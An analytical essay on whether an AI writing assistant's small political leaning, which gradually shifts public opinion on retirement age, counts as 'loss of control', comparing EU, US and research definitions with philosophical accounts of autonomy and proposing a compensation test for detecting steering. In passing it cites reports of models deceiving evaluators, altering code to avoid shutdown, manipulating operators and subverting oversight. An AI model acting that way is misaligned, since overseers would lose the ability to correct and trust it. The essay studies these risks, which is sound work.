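If the drift is not loss of control under the code, the obvious alternative is harmful manipulation, the code's term for the risk of a model "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means can be persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The case partly fits this description, since the assistant affects a large population and the code places particular emphasis on influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

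But the drift fits neither category, because strategy and targeting both require someone with an aim. In the case described, neither the company nor the assistant has one.

The gap is smaller in the variant where managers discover the leaning and keep it, because they have made a choice. Even so, a regulator would struggle to prove a strategy from a decision to do nothing. The strategy would be plain if the managers strengthened the leaning whenever the polls disappointed them. The word "enabling" also matters here, because a model whose leanings a company can change with one sentence makes manipulation easier, even if nobody has used it that way yet. A company could reasonably assess that risk of misuse, but it might never measure the drift that is already under way.

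The code does require companies to list risks beyond the four it names, including other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its examples include risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information, so the drift belongs on that first list. The drift also has several features that, according to the code, contribute to a systemic risk: it grows with the number of users, it may be hard to reverse, and a very small number of companies can cause it.

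To stay on the list, however, a risk must also be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This requirement is the main obstacle, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found the leanings in small models that anyone can download, such as Gemma 3 12B, as well as in a proprietary one. A company could argue that an ordinary model would have nudged the public just as much, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. A plausible reply is that better models write better prose, which people are more likely to accept without changes, but someone would need to measure this.

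The company first makes this judgement itself. The EU's AI Office could influence it, because companies must take account of relevant information that the office sends them or publishes. A notice from the office about leanings in editing tools would not make the drift a systemic risk, but companies that follow the code would have to consider the drift. The code also endorses precaution where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, which is largely the case for drift.

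### The rest of EU law

Tsirtsis and colleagues examine the legislation behind the code and find an "accountability gap". They point to the limits of the election rules and the Digital Services Act, and to the AI Act's documentation duties. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it tested the model and to tell other developers about its capabilities and limitations. It is unclear whether providers must test for leanings in edited text or disclose any they find.

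The Act also has a rule on labelling AI content, but it mainly covers fake images, audio and video. It applies to text only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule is not meant for a citizen's message to a friend about pensions.

For researchers, the most useful parts of the Digital Services Act may be its rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. These platforms must undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. That access could help researchers find out whether these design choices influence opinions or votes, because the platforms hold much of the data needed to study effects on whole populations. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the AI Act could apply if research showed such an influence. But they doubt that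 regulators will enforce the rules, and they cite a report that all platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for data access.

### RAND, California and the US Senate

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails "to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic.

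The retirement-age case fits part of this definition, since oversight failed when nobody checked for the leaning, and the consequence was unintended. But the assistant is not autonomous in any strong sense, because it edits a message when someone asks and then stops. A six-point rise in support for a pension reform is also not a potential catastrophe. A version of the definition that didn't require autonomy or a potential catastrophe would probably include the case, because oversight can fail without anyone noticing and without the AI doing anything unusual.

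California's Senate Bill 53 is simpler to apply because its reporting duty covers loss of control only where someone dies or is injured. The drift from AI models' diffuse influence therefore falls outside that duty, however "control" is defined.

The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has the broadest definition. As Stix and colleagues quote it, an AI system is out of control if it does any one of several things, including subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming", deviating from rules that people have set, and operating beyond its intended scope. The definition also covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

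If the company told its assistant to preserve each writer's meaning, the drift meets the definition on a literal reading. So does a chatbot that writes 600 words when the user asked for 500. A court might avoid such a broad reading by applying the closing words about harm to humanity to the whole list, which the word "otherwise" gives some support for. The drift would then count only if someone could show that it harmed humanity, which would be very hard with a pension reform that many people want. The stakes are modest because the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are, not declare an emergency when one occurs.

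| Definition | What people must control | Must the AI act against people? | Must the loss be lasting? | Is the retirement-age case loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI systems | Yes, since the chapter covers only active loss | Yes, or extremely costly to reverse | No |
| Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann | Advanced AI systems | No | Yes, with no clear path back | Not by itself, but perhaps an early step |
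| EU code of practice, European Commission | A model | No | No | No, unless the company has tried to remove the leaning and failed |
| RAND, Somani and colleagues | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | No | No | No |
| California Senate Bill 53 | A frontier AI model | Not specified | Not specified | No, because nobody dies or suffers injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | An AI system's compliance with its instructions, rules and scope | No | No | Yes on a literal reading |

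### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to clarify these definitions by reviewing the scenarios described in 130 works on loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Twelve of these were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage.

They compare the scenarios by *severity*, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" does limited damage and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, possibly at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, and the main example is human extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US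 government assessment of national-level threats. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and the other four are strict.

Stix and colleagues explain persistence with a row of falling dominoes. It measures how hard it is to stop the fall, not how hard it is to stand the dominoes up again. In the variant of the retirement-age case where support stays at 56 after the company removes the leaning, the harmful process was easy to stop. The case would therefore score low on persistence, even though the change in opinion is permanent.

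The scale also can't represent a mild but long-lasting event, which is how many people would describe the drift. Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same economic figure for both measures. Every scenario therefore lies on a single diagonal line, and the graph in effect shows only cost. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and suggest that health or wellbeing might work better.

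The team left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, but the graph also required an estimate of each scenario's cost. This requirement weakens another of the team's arguments for reading the EU code narrowly, that the literature contains no concrete scenario as mild as a deviation. A shift in public opinion is hard to put a price on, so its absence from the 12 scenarios doesn't show that experts considered it and decided it wasn't loss of control.

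Stix and colleagues are more open to gradual loss of control than their scale suggests. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost, and they accept that some minor deviations could be early signs of something worse. But the rest of their analysis covers only bounded and strict loss of control.

### A report that expects gradual influence

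Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) seem at first to take the opposite view. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, they expect loss of control to emerge gradually, "with models exerting influence across social, economic, and decision-making domains", which is close to a description of diffuse, correlated influence.

Their definition is also more favourable than most to counting this case as loss of control. It describes an AI system that has diverged so far from authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted *outcomes*. A few pages later, though, the definition says instead that the operator can't return the *system* to an earlier safe state. The difference is decisive in the variant where the change can't be undone, because the company can restore the assistant in an afternoon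 but can't restore public opinion. The second wording excludes that variant, while the first comes close to including it, provided that an instruction to preserve meaning counts as an authorised constraint.

The seven warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose to monitor would not detect the drift. They are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and "model and behavior drift". The last refers to a model whose alignment gets worse over time, while the assistant's pull towards 70 never changes. Deception is perhaps the closest, since readers take an edited message for their friend's own view and end up with a slightly false belief about the friend. But even deception fits poorly, and an analyst using the six-level warning scale would probably put the assistant at level 0, normal operation.

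In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that loss of control in 2026 is a gradual erosion of human oversight that has already begun. Her examples are models that deceive evaluators, change code to avoid shutdown or manipulate operators. These are all cases of active loss of control, though they build up slowly.

A gradual loss of control need not be passive, and Barrett and colleagues' survey of the literature lists speed separately from the active–passive distinction. An AI system could work against its overseers for years, and a government could hand over a vital decision in a single day. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mostly have a gradual and active process in mind. The drift is gradual but passive, so their expectation of slow change gives it less support than it seems to.

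### Whether the definition should stay narrow

The best argument for a narrow definition is that emergency planners need one they can act on. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting such incidents. An official could act on a definition that requires an AI system to be operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly to regain. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, which is of this kind, as the basis for a response plan that starts with containing the system and neutralising the threat. Such a plan would not suit an editing assistant with a slight lean on pensions, because there would be nothing to contain.

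A broad definition would also count nearly every language model on the market as out of control. Tsirtsis and colleagues found significant leanings in most of the combinations of model and topic they tested. If each of these counted as loss of control, the term would no longer help anyone tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Counting only leanings above a certain size would reduce the number of cases, but nobody yet knows how much drift a leaning of a given size produces.

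Critics of the narrow definition can accept all this and still object that existing research and rules together leave nobody responsible for measuring the drift, which could affect a whole country. Bengio and colleagues leave passive loss of control to a chapter that covers it only in part. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* excludes passive loss of control, and Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment. The EU code has a category for models that escape direction and one for strategic manipulation, but the drift fits neither. Each of these choices is reasonable, since researchers have to limit their scope and laws need definite terms.

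That is a serious complaint about how institutions divide up the work, but it doesn't show that the drift is loss of control of an AI system. The EU could add opinion leanings to the code as a named risk, with its own tests and threshold, without changing the definition of loss of control. This would suit the drift better than an emergency plan, since the remedy is to measure edits and correct them.

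The weakness of this solution is that someone has to create the new category. Laws, company policies and research budgets already cover loss of control, but very few cover drift in public opinion. People who want the drift taken seriously therefore have a practical reason to call it loss of control, whether or not the term fits.

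## Definitions that ask whether people can set and achieve their own goals

Chin and colleagues focus more on people's control over their own affairs than on control over an AI system. Their framework therefore fits the retirement-age case better than the official definitions do.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. Under this definition, nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery, because nobody can win one reliably. The definition also excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion, so people don't control the sunrise, which would happen whatever they did.

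An "entity" is whoever sets a goal, and can be a person, a company or a loose group such as a research community. A "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach that goal. The two can overlap. When a country decides on its retirement age, the country is the entity, and its conversations, polls, elections and parliament make up most of the system. An AI assistant becomes part of the system too once it chooses the wording in most of those conversations.

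### The four requirements

Chin and colleagues think an entity needs four things to be in control. To apply this definition to the case, we need to pick a goal. A reasonable one is that the country should set a retirement age that reflects what its citizens think.

The entity must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. The citizens can do this because they still campaign, vote and change their minds, whereas a patient in a coma or a deadlocked parliament can't. Chin and colleagues also describe a milder failure called "goal shift", a gradual change in priorities, as when researchers who set out to publish good work end up trying to publish as much as possible. Goal shift is a failure only if the new goals are unattainable or get in the way of higher ones. A higher retirement age is attainable, so a shift towards that goal is a failure only if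 it gets in the way of the citizens' higher goals.

The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as when a thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heat. In the retirement-age case, the clearest failure is in sensing. People learn what others think partly from their messages, which the assistant has edited. Even after support has settled at about 56, the average message reads as 59, so people who rely on messages still overestimate their neighbours' support by nearly three points. Chin and colleagues would call this biased sensing, because the error is always in the same direction. They compare it to a bus company that plans its routes from app data and keeps overlooking elderly passengers. An opinion poll would correct the estimate but wouldn't reveal the cause of the error. The rest of the loop is sound, but people don't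 act to correct a leaning they haven't noticed.

The third requirement is "requisite variety", an idea from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A system needs enough different responses to cope with whatever disturbs it, so a heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A writer could undo an edit in seconds, but the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment rarely changed the AI's version. Similarly, the citizens could resist the drift but mostly don't.

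Chin and colleagues think humanity as a whole gets its variety from having many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to language models by late 2025. They worry that mistakes shared by a few systems will replace the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers. This extends the earlier point about correlated influence from edits to decisions.

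Finally, the goals of a system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company loses control of its parcels if a driver steals them, even if the driver controls the truck perfectly. In the retirement-age case, the writers want to say what they think, but the assistant's edits shift what they say towards 70. Chin and colleagues are willing to attribute goals to a system based on its behaviour, so they could describe this tendency as a misaligned goal. It is only a disposition, but the edits still work against the writers' aim.

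Chin and colleagues make nearly the same argument about humanity. Humanity's goals emerge as billions of people argue, persuade and imitate each other, without any parliament choosing them, and AI now filters much of what those people read. Even a modest bias in this filtering could change what people want politically if it compounds across a population for months or years. Chin and colleagues call this a failure of goal alignment that doesn't require any AI to seize control.

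The argument fits the retirement-age case more closely than its evidence does. One experiment studied the feed on X, which selects posts rather than rewording them. In the other, GPT-4 argued for positions that researchers had assigned to it. Compounding also isn't guaranteed if people are stubborn. The claim is a plausible extrapolation that nobody has tested on an assistant's default leaning.

### When the goals themselves change

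Suppose the drift is complete and most citizens now favour a higher retirement age. They elect a parliament that promises to raise it, and the parliament does. The citizens have set an attainable goal and achieved it, so on a literal reading of the definition they are in control.

If the assistant had instead tampered with the ballots so that the reform passed against the voters' wishes, the voters would clearly have lost control, yet changing their minds leads to the same law. Taken literally, the definition even counts this more thorough kind of influence as increasing people's control, because people achieve their goals more often when their wishes have shifted towards what they are likely to get. The definition excludes foregone conclusions, but that rules out only the extreme version, in which people come to want whatever was going to happen anyway.

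Chin and colleagues acknowledge that a person whose goals drift under the influence of AI experiences this as a change in what she authentically prefers. To address this problem, they arrange goals in a hierarchy, with everyday operational goals at the bottom and ideals at the top. They say a person has lost control if her lower goals no longer serve her higher ones, even if she achieves the lower ones. For example, someone radicalised by online videos may still want a fair and peaceful society but now pursue it in ways that make it less likely.

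Appealing to higher goals works well for the radical but badly for pensions. A citizen's higher goals might include a secure old age and fairness between generations, and the country is arguing about whether a later retirement serves them. If it does, the drift has moved her closer to those goals, and if it doesn't, she has lost control. The two answers would swap if the assistant pulled towards 30 instead. Judging whether she has lost control therefore requires judging the pension policy.

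The higher goals could drift too. The same assistant edits messages about fairness and old age, and it may lean on those as well.

A better candidate is a goal about procedure, such as wanting to make up one's own mind. The drift interferes with that goal whichever way it pushes opinion, so whether it counts as loss of control no longer depends on the merits of the reform. Few people have stated such a goal, but Chin and colleagues allow for goals that we can only infer from behaviour. The behaviour here is ambiguous, because people who accept edits without checking them may not mind the influence or may not know about it. To find out which, someone would have to tell them about the influence and see how they respond.

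### What people would endorse on reflection

Philosophers have studied this problem as one of autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy in the most influential accounts depends on whether a person identifies with her own desires. For Harry Frankfurt, this means she must want the desire to move her to act. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't would fail this test.

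Political opinions too easily pass the test of whether people endorse them. A smoker can crave a cigarette while disapproving of the craving, but a citizen who thinks the retirement age should rise will normally also think she is right to think so. If she didn't, she would already have begun to change her mind. We therefore learn little more by asking whether she endorses her view than by asking what it is.

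The encyclopedia also describes the well-known objection that if manipulation or oppression has distorted a person's desires, it may also have distorted her reflection on them. Checking that reflection requires further reflection, and so on without end. This is a practical difficulty in the retirement-age case, because a citizen who wants to think the matter over may write to friends through the assistant and read their edited replies. The variant in which people reflect and endorse their new view avoids some of this difficulty, because they read unedited arguments from both sides.

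### How the view came about

A person can hold an opinion she approves of but acquired in a way she would object to. The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, therefore makes autonomy depend partly on history. A trait is a person's own if she could reflect on how it arose without wanting to reject it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her long ago. If knowing this would make her reject the cause, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone who thinks her upbringing was too strict, but accepts how she turned out, remains autonomous. The reflection also mustn't be distorted, for instance by drugs, intimidation or an education that left little room for questions.

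The test depends on how people would react if they learned of the models' influence, so it applies even if nobody notices the drift. A citizen who never hears about the models' leaning passes if she would not have minded it, but fails if she would have been appalled, even if she goes on voting contentedly.

Christman's test is hard to fail, because the person has to feel alienated from the trait, as if it were an external force constricting her, and want to be rid of it. Suppose a citizen learns that a writing assistant has added six points to her country's support for the reform. She may be annoyed with the company, but she is unlikely to feel as alienated from her opinion on pensions as the revolutionary does from her cause. She also can't tell how much of her view came from the assistant, because the six points are an average and she watched the news and argued with her brother during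 the same period.

An earlier version of the test is stricter. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's original conditions, under which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Many citizens would surely have switched the assistant off for political messages if they had known about its leaning. Citizens who learn of the leaning, study both sides and keep their new view may therefore fail the earlier test, because they would have resisted the process, but pass the later one, because they don't repudiate the result.

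The later version seems more sensible for opinions, because under the earlier one, someone who learned a fact from a teacher she would have preferred to avoid could never make that knowledge her own. If the later version is right, real endorsement restores the citizens' autonomy with respect to the view they now hold, though they can still complain about how the company treated them.

Both versions test one person at a time, so they are poorly suited to diffuse influence. Every citizen might not object to the influence because its effect on her was tiny. Each would then count as autonomous, even though average support has moved six points and a law may have passed as a result. One could apply the test to the whole public by publishing the models' leaning and seeing whether support falls back. That would measure something useful, but it goes beyond the purpose of Christman's account of personal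 autonomy.

The autonomy chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that biased information environments threaten "authenticity" (having values of one's own) by distorting how people form beliefs and values. An assistant that slants most of a country's messages would fit this description, since no manipulator is necessary. However, the chapter calls it highly speculative that damage to individuals' autonomy could add up to wider social effects, and finds that researchers lack methods to detect such effects.

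An unbiased environment is also hard to define, since parents, schools and newspapers have always shaped people's politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *basic* autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, from *ideal* autonomy, which few people, if any, achieve. A six-point push can't deprive people of basic autonomy unless many ordinary influences already do, though it could take them a little further from the ideal.

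### A comparison with deliberative polls

Researchers can study what people would think on reflection by asking a sample of them to reflect. In a deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again.

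*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for judging the influence of AI. The study covered 65 policy proposals, grouped into 12 topics such as tax reform, voting rules and energy. About half of the proposals concerned chatbots themselves. Each of the 4,088 American participants talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Participants had a 75% chance of discussing a policy topic; otherwise, they joined a control group that chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

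Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed policy said the model had changed their views. On a ten-point scale, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points for the political questions and 1.30 for the questions about AI. These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't measure a net shift like the one in the retirement-age case.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the net change on each proposal with the change in the earlier deliberative poll. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support through conversations with a model. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the AI questions (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, which is further evidence that their influence is correlated.

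Deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on the same ten-point scale, whereas talking to a model barely changed the gap. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter their users more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

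They treat the overall match as initial evidence that models influence people in a way broadly consistent with informed deliberation. They also warn that two processes can move opinion in the same direction by different means, and that the polls have limits too, since someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials.

The study is mildly encouraging for the variant in which people endorse their new view, since it suggests that at least some opinions formed with a model's help would survive a careful look at both sides. But it provides little evidence about drift that comes from edits. A conversation about tax reform gives a person arguments that she can weigh and reject, while an edit that turns "may" into "will" gives readers no new argument, and they don't know that it happened. The editing experiments don't suggest that the models were following good arguments either,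 since Gemma moved tweets towards approval of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

A deliberative poll on the retirement age would be a more direct test. Participants would arrive with average support at 56. If support stayed at 56 after deliberation, they would have endorsed the new view, and if it fell back to 50, they would have dropped that view once they had time to think. To follow Christman, the organisers would also have to tell participants about the assistant's leaning, perhaps telling only half of them to see whether knowing makes a difference. Even then, a fall to 50 might be unrelated to the assistant, because deliberation often changes opinions that AI has not influenced. A comparison group that had never read edited messages would help, but would be hard to find in this country.

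### Meaningful human control

Suppose the poll ends at 56, so the assistant has led the country to the view that careful thought would have produced. With a neutral point of 30, the same assistant would have led the country to 44, which the same careful thought would presumably have rejected. The good result was therefore luck, and the country was no more in control of it than a passenger is in control of a driverless car that takes a wrong turn and ends up at a better restaurant.

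One theory of control does exclude luck of this kind. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed it for the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's wrongful killings. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that adding a human supervisor doesn't solve this problem if the machine acts faster than the supervisor can follow. So control has to be "meaningful", which requires two conditions. The first is *tracking*, which means that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons. The second is *tracing*, which means that at least one person who designs or operates the system must understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

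According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons than on whether they directly cause each action, so a system can track reasons without anyone operating it directly. We can estimate how well the retirement-age assistant does this, because it turns an opinion *x* into 0.8*x* + 14. If a writer hears a good argument and her support rises by 10 points, the support in her message rises by 8, so the assistant mostly follows her reasons. It also adds 14 points to every message, whatever anyone's reasons are.

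The same calculation works for the whole population. With everyone's stubbornness at 0.3, average support settles at about

$$0.68 \times \text{starting average} + 22.$$

If the citizens had started out 10 points more supportive, the final average would have been about 7 points higher with the assistant and 10 points higher without it. On this measure, people's original views still affect public opinion, but the assistant reduces their effect by about a third.

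The writers' immediate reason for using the assistant is to get clear, well-written messages, and it provides them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. In this case, the writers' distant reasons are to let their friends know what they really think and to have the country decide on that basis.

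If nobody at the company notices the drift, tracing fails, because nobody there understands that the assistant has a leaning on pensions. If the managers discover the leaning and keep it, both conditions may be satisfied. They understand the leaning and can answer for it, and the assistant now does what they have reason to want. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that, in this theory, the conditions need to hold for only some of the people involved. An assistant whose leaning the managers chose to keep could therefore be under *more* meaningful human control than one whose leaning nobody knew about.

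That makes sense in a theory designed to ensure that someone is responsible, even if it sounds perverse. A public that wants to hold somebody to account is better off with a manager who made a decision than with an accident of training. But this doesn't mean the citizens are in control. For that, the assistant would have to track the citizens' reasons. The theory implies that they lack control only if we first decide that their reasons are the relevant ones, as they surely are in a debate about the country's pensions.

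### Missed trains

Chin and colleagues agree that their definition makes loss of control common. Their examples include people who miss trains and governments that lose elections. A critic could object that a term covering both a missed train and a rogue superintelligence is too broad to be useful.

On this view, control always belongs to someone in particular and applies to goals at a particular level. A traveller who misses her train and catches the next one has lost control of her timetable but not of her journey. Similarly, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Losing control of a part matters most when it leads to losing control of the larger goals that the part served.

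By this standard the drift is more serious than a missed train, because it affects what a whole country wants. But the effect is slight, and Chin and colleagues don't say how to weigh the level of a goal against the size of the loss. They also accept that levels depend on perspective, since hiring a driver is routine for a delivery company but may be a major decision for the driver. So their definition can include the drift, but it doesn't settle how much people should worry about it.

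This is a serious weakness in a legal trigger but a smaller one in a diagnostic tool. In the retirement-age case, the four requirements locate the fault in the biased picture people get of what others think, which the label "loss of control" could not do by itself.

### Whether there was any control to lose

The other objection is that humanity never had collective control, so AI can't take it away. Chin and colleagues mention this argument and discuss a related one by Watson and Brezovec, social theorists who call control a collapsing fantasy. Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but can't command it. This is plausible for public opinion. Nobody chose the original 50 on the retirement age, and it was a by-product of millions of conversations, just as the later 56 was.

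Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec set the standard too high. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. People can likewise influence a society by changing its rules and incentives, and if that reliably gets them what they want, it is a form of control. Humanity has occasionally done this for the whole planet. For example, it detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer has been recovering.

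The ozone example shows that collective control is possible, but not that anyone had it over opinion about pensions. It is more helpful here to ask who had control, and at what level. An individual writer controlled the wording of her messages and has given up some of that control, though she could take it back at any time. The electorate controlled the law through its votes and still does. Nobody controlled the average opinion, so the objection is right about that.

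But the public's average opinion used to follow its members' own views fully, and now it does so only partly. This is a partial loss of democratic control if such control means that policy follows the views people form among themselves, but it is no loss if control means only that voters can choose their laws and replace their government.

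## Whether control can be lost when no one takes it

The retirement-age assistant weakens the link between public opinion and people's own views, but it has no wish to do so. A sceptic can therefore object to calling this a "loss of control". On this view, control requires a controller that wants something from the thing it controls. The assistant wants nothing from the public, so it doesn't control the public, and the public hasn't lost control.

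Everything in this argument is plausible except the last step.

### What a controller needs

Daniel Dennett's account of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, supports the sceptic's premise. He says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A driver controls a car because she can make it turn, speed up or stop as she likes. A farmer who wants rain doesn't control the weather, because he can't make it rain. The assistant can move public opinion to some extent, but it doesn't want public opinion to be in any particular state.

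Requiring a want separates control from causation. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of dice. In a deterministic world, how the thrower's hand moves determines how the dice land, yet the thrower has no control over the numbers. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) makes the same distinction with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A pilot can correct a drone in flight, whereas a gunner causes the whole path of a shell but can't change it after firing. The assistant's edits are more like shells, since nothing corrects their effect on the country after the writer presses send.

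Dennett also describes a weaker sense of control, which he attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In this sense, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. The assistant would then have some control over public opinion, because moving its neutral point from 70 to 80 would raise average support by about three points in the simple model. Babcock and McShea adopt this weaker sense for their work on beetles and bacteria. This sense is less useful here, because it also allows a recession or a hot summer to control people's opinions.

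Thermostats are a harder case for the sceptic. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but few people would say it wants anything. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* discusses control systems of this kind, which move whatever they measure towards a fixed value, the set-point. Engineers may call the set-point a goal, but they can explain how the system works by treating it as a causal disposition.

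The assistant doesn't control public opinion, even if control is defined broadly enough to include what a thermostat does. Its neutral point of 70 is a disposition, like a thermostat's setting, but a thermostat measures the temperature of the room it heats, while the assistant takes in one message at a time and has no measurement of average opinion. At most, it has weak control over individual messages, since it moves each one only a fifth of the way toward 70 and never checks the result.

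### Losing control to nobody

People can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Suppose a driver hits a patch of ice and turns the wheel, but the car goes straight on. She has lost control of the car, but the ice hasn't gained it, because ice has no preference about where the car goes. The sceptic therefore can't conclude that the public has kept control just because no one else has gained it.

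Babcock and McShea give a similar example, a swimmer caught in a rip current. He can still move a little, but the current carries him out to sea. The current controls him in Skinner's sense but not in Dennett's. On either view, he no longer controls where he is going.

Chin and colleagues define being in control without mentioning control *over* anything, so they avoid the sceptic's premise. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest. He lacks control over whether he eats, though nobody has taken his crops.

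These examples show that people can lose control without anyone taking it, but not that the citizens in the retirement-age case have lost it. Those citizens are much better off than a driver on ice. We can see how much better off by using Dennett's definition to ask what they can still drive into the states they want.

They can still do this with the law and never could with average opinion, so the clearest difference is in what a person can tell her friends. As long as writers accept the edits, a message from the firmest opponent, at 0, now comes out at 14, and one from the firmest supporter, at 100, comes out at 94, so nobody can send a message outside that range.

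Between those limits, a writer who knew about the pull could correct for it by writing a message at 45 when she wanted it to read as 50. So her loss of control depends mostly on her not noticing the pull.

Babcock and McShea, following Dennett, treat control as a matter of degree, and observe that a minivan gives its driver less control than a Porsche does. By that standard, the citizens have lost a little control over what they tell each other, even though no agent has taken it, and they could recover most of it as soon as they learned of the leaning.

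### A test for steering

In the retirement-age case, the assistant has no aim by assumption. With a real assistant, someone would have to find out whether it has one. A model that only leans towards a higher retirement age could produce the same edits for months as a model that is trying to bring one about.

Watching public opinion wouldn't settle the question. Babcock and McShea, drawing on the philosopher Ernest Nagel, describe two marks of a goal-directed process, *persistence* (a tendency to return to a path after a disturbance) and *plasticity* (a tendency to find that path from different starting points). Average support for a higher retirement age has persistence. If a strike temporarily pushed it down to 40, it would recover in the simple model to about 47 after one round of discussion and 51 after two, and eventually return to 56.

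But without the assistant, support would climb back to 50 in much the same way, because people still give weight to their original opinions. So persistence doesn't show that anyone is steering. Babcock and McShea intend their standard to be easy to meet, and they count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed.

A better test would change the circumstances and check whether the person can adapt. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, imagines a hopeless baseball player called Frankie who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, and his swing caused it, but he would almost certainly have missed if the ball had come in slightly faster or an inch higher. For Shepherd, how much control a person has depends on how often she would carry out the same intention across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances.

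The most informative way to test for steering is to change which means are available. Winning distinguishes an *open-ended* controller, which selects a means because it suits the goal, from a *closed-ended* one, which has a fixed relation between input and output. His example is fumarase, an enzyme involved in respiration. Someone who thought fumarase would react with a different molecule if that were more helpful would be treating it as an open-ended controller, when it has only a fixed chemical tendency.

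This suggests a *compensation test*, in which testers block the influence in one channel and see whether it grows in another. Suppose the assistant also answers questions about pensions and summarises the news. Testers first find that its answers and summaries favour a higher retirement age by 3 points. They then replace its edits to pension messages with a plain spelling checker, and give it the same questions and articles again. If the answers and summaries still lean by 3 points, the assistant leans in several places but shows no sign of an aim. If they now lean by 6 points, and fall back to 3 when the edits resume, it is compensating for the blocked edits.

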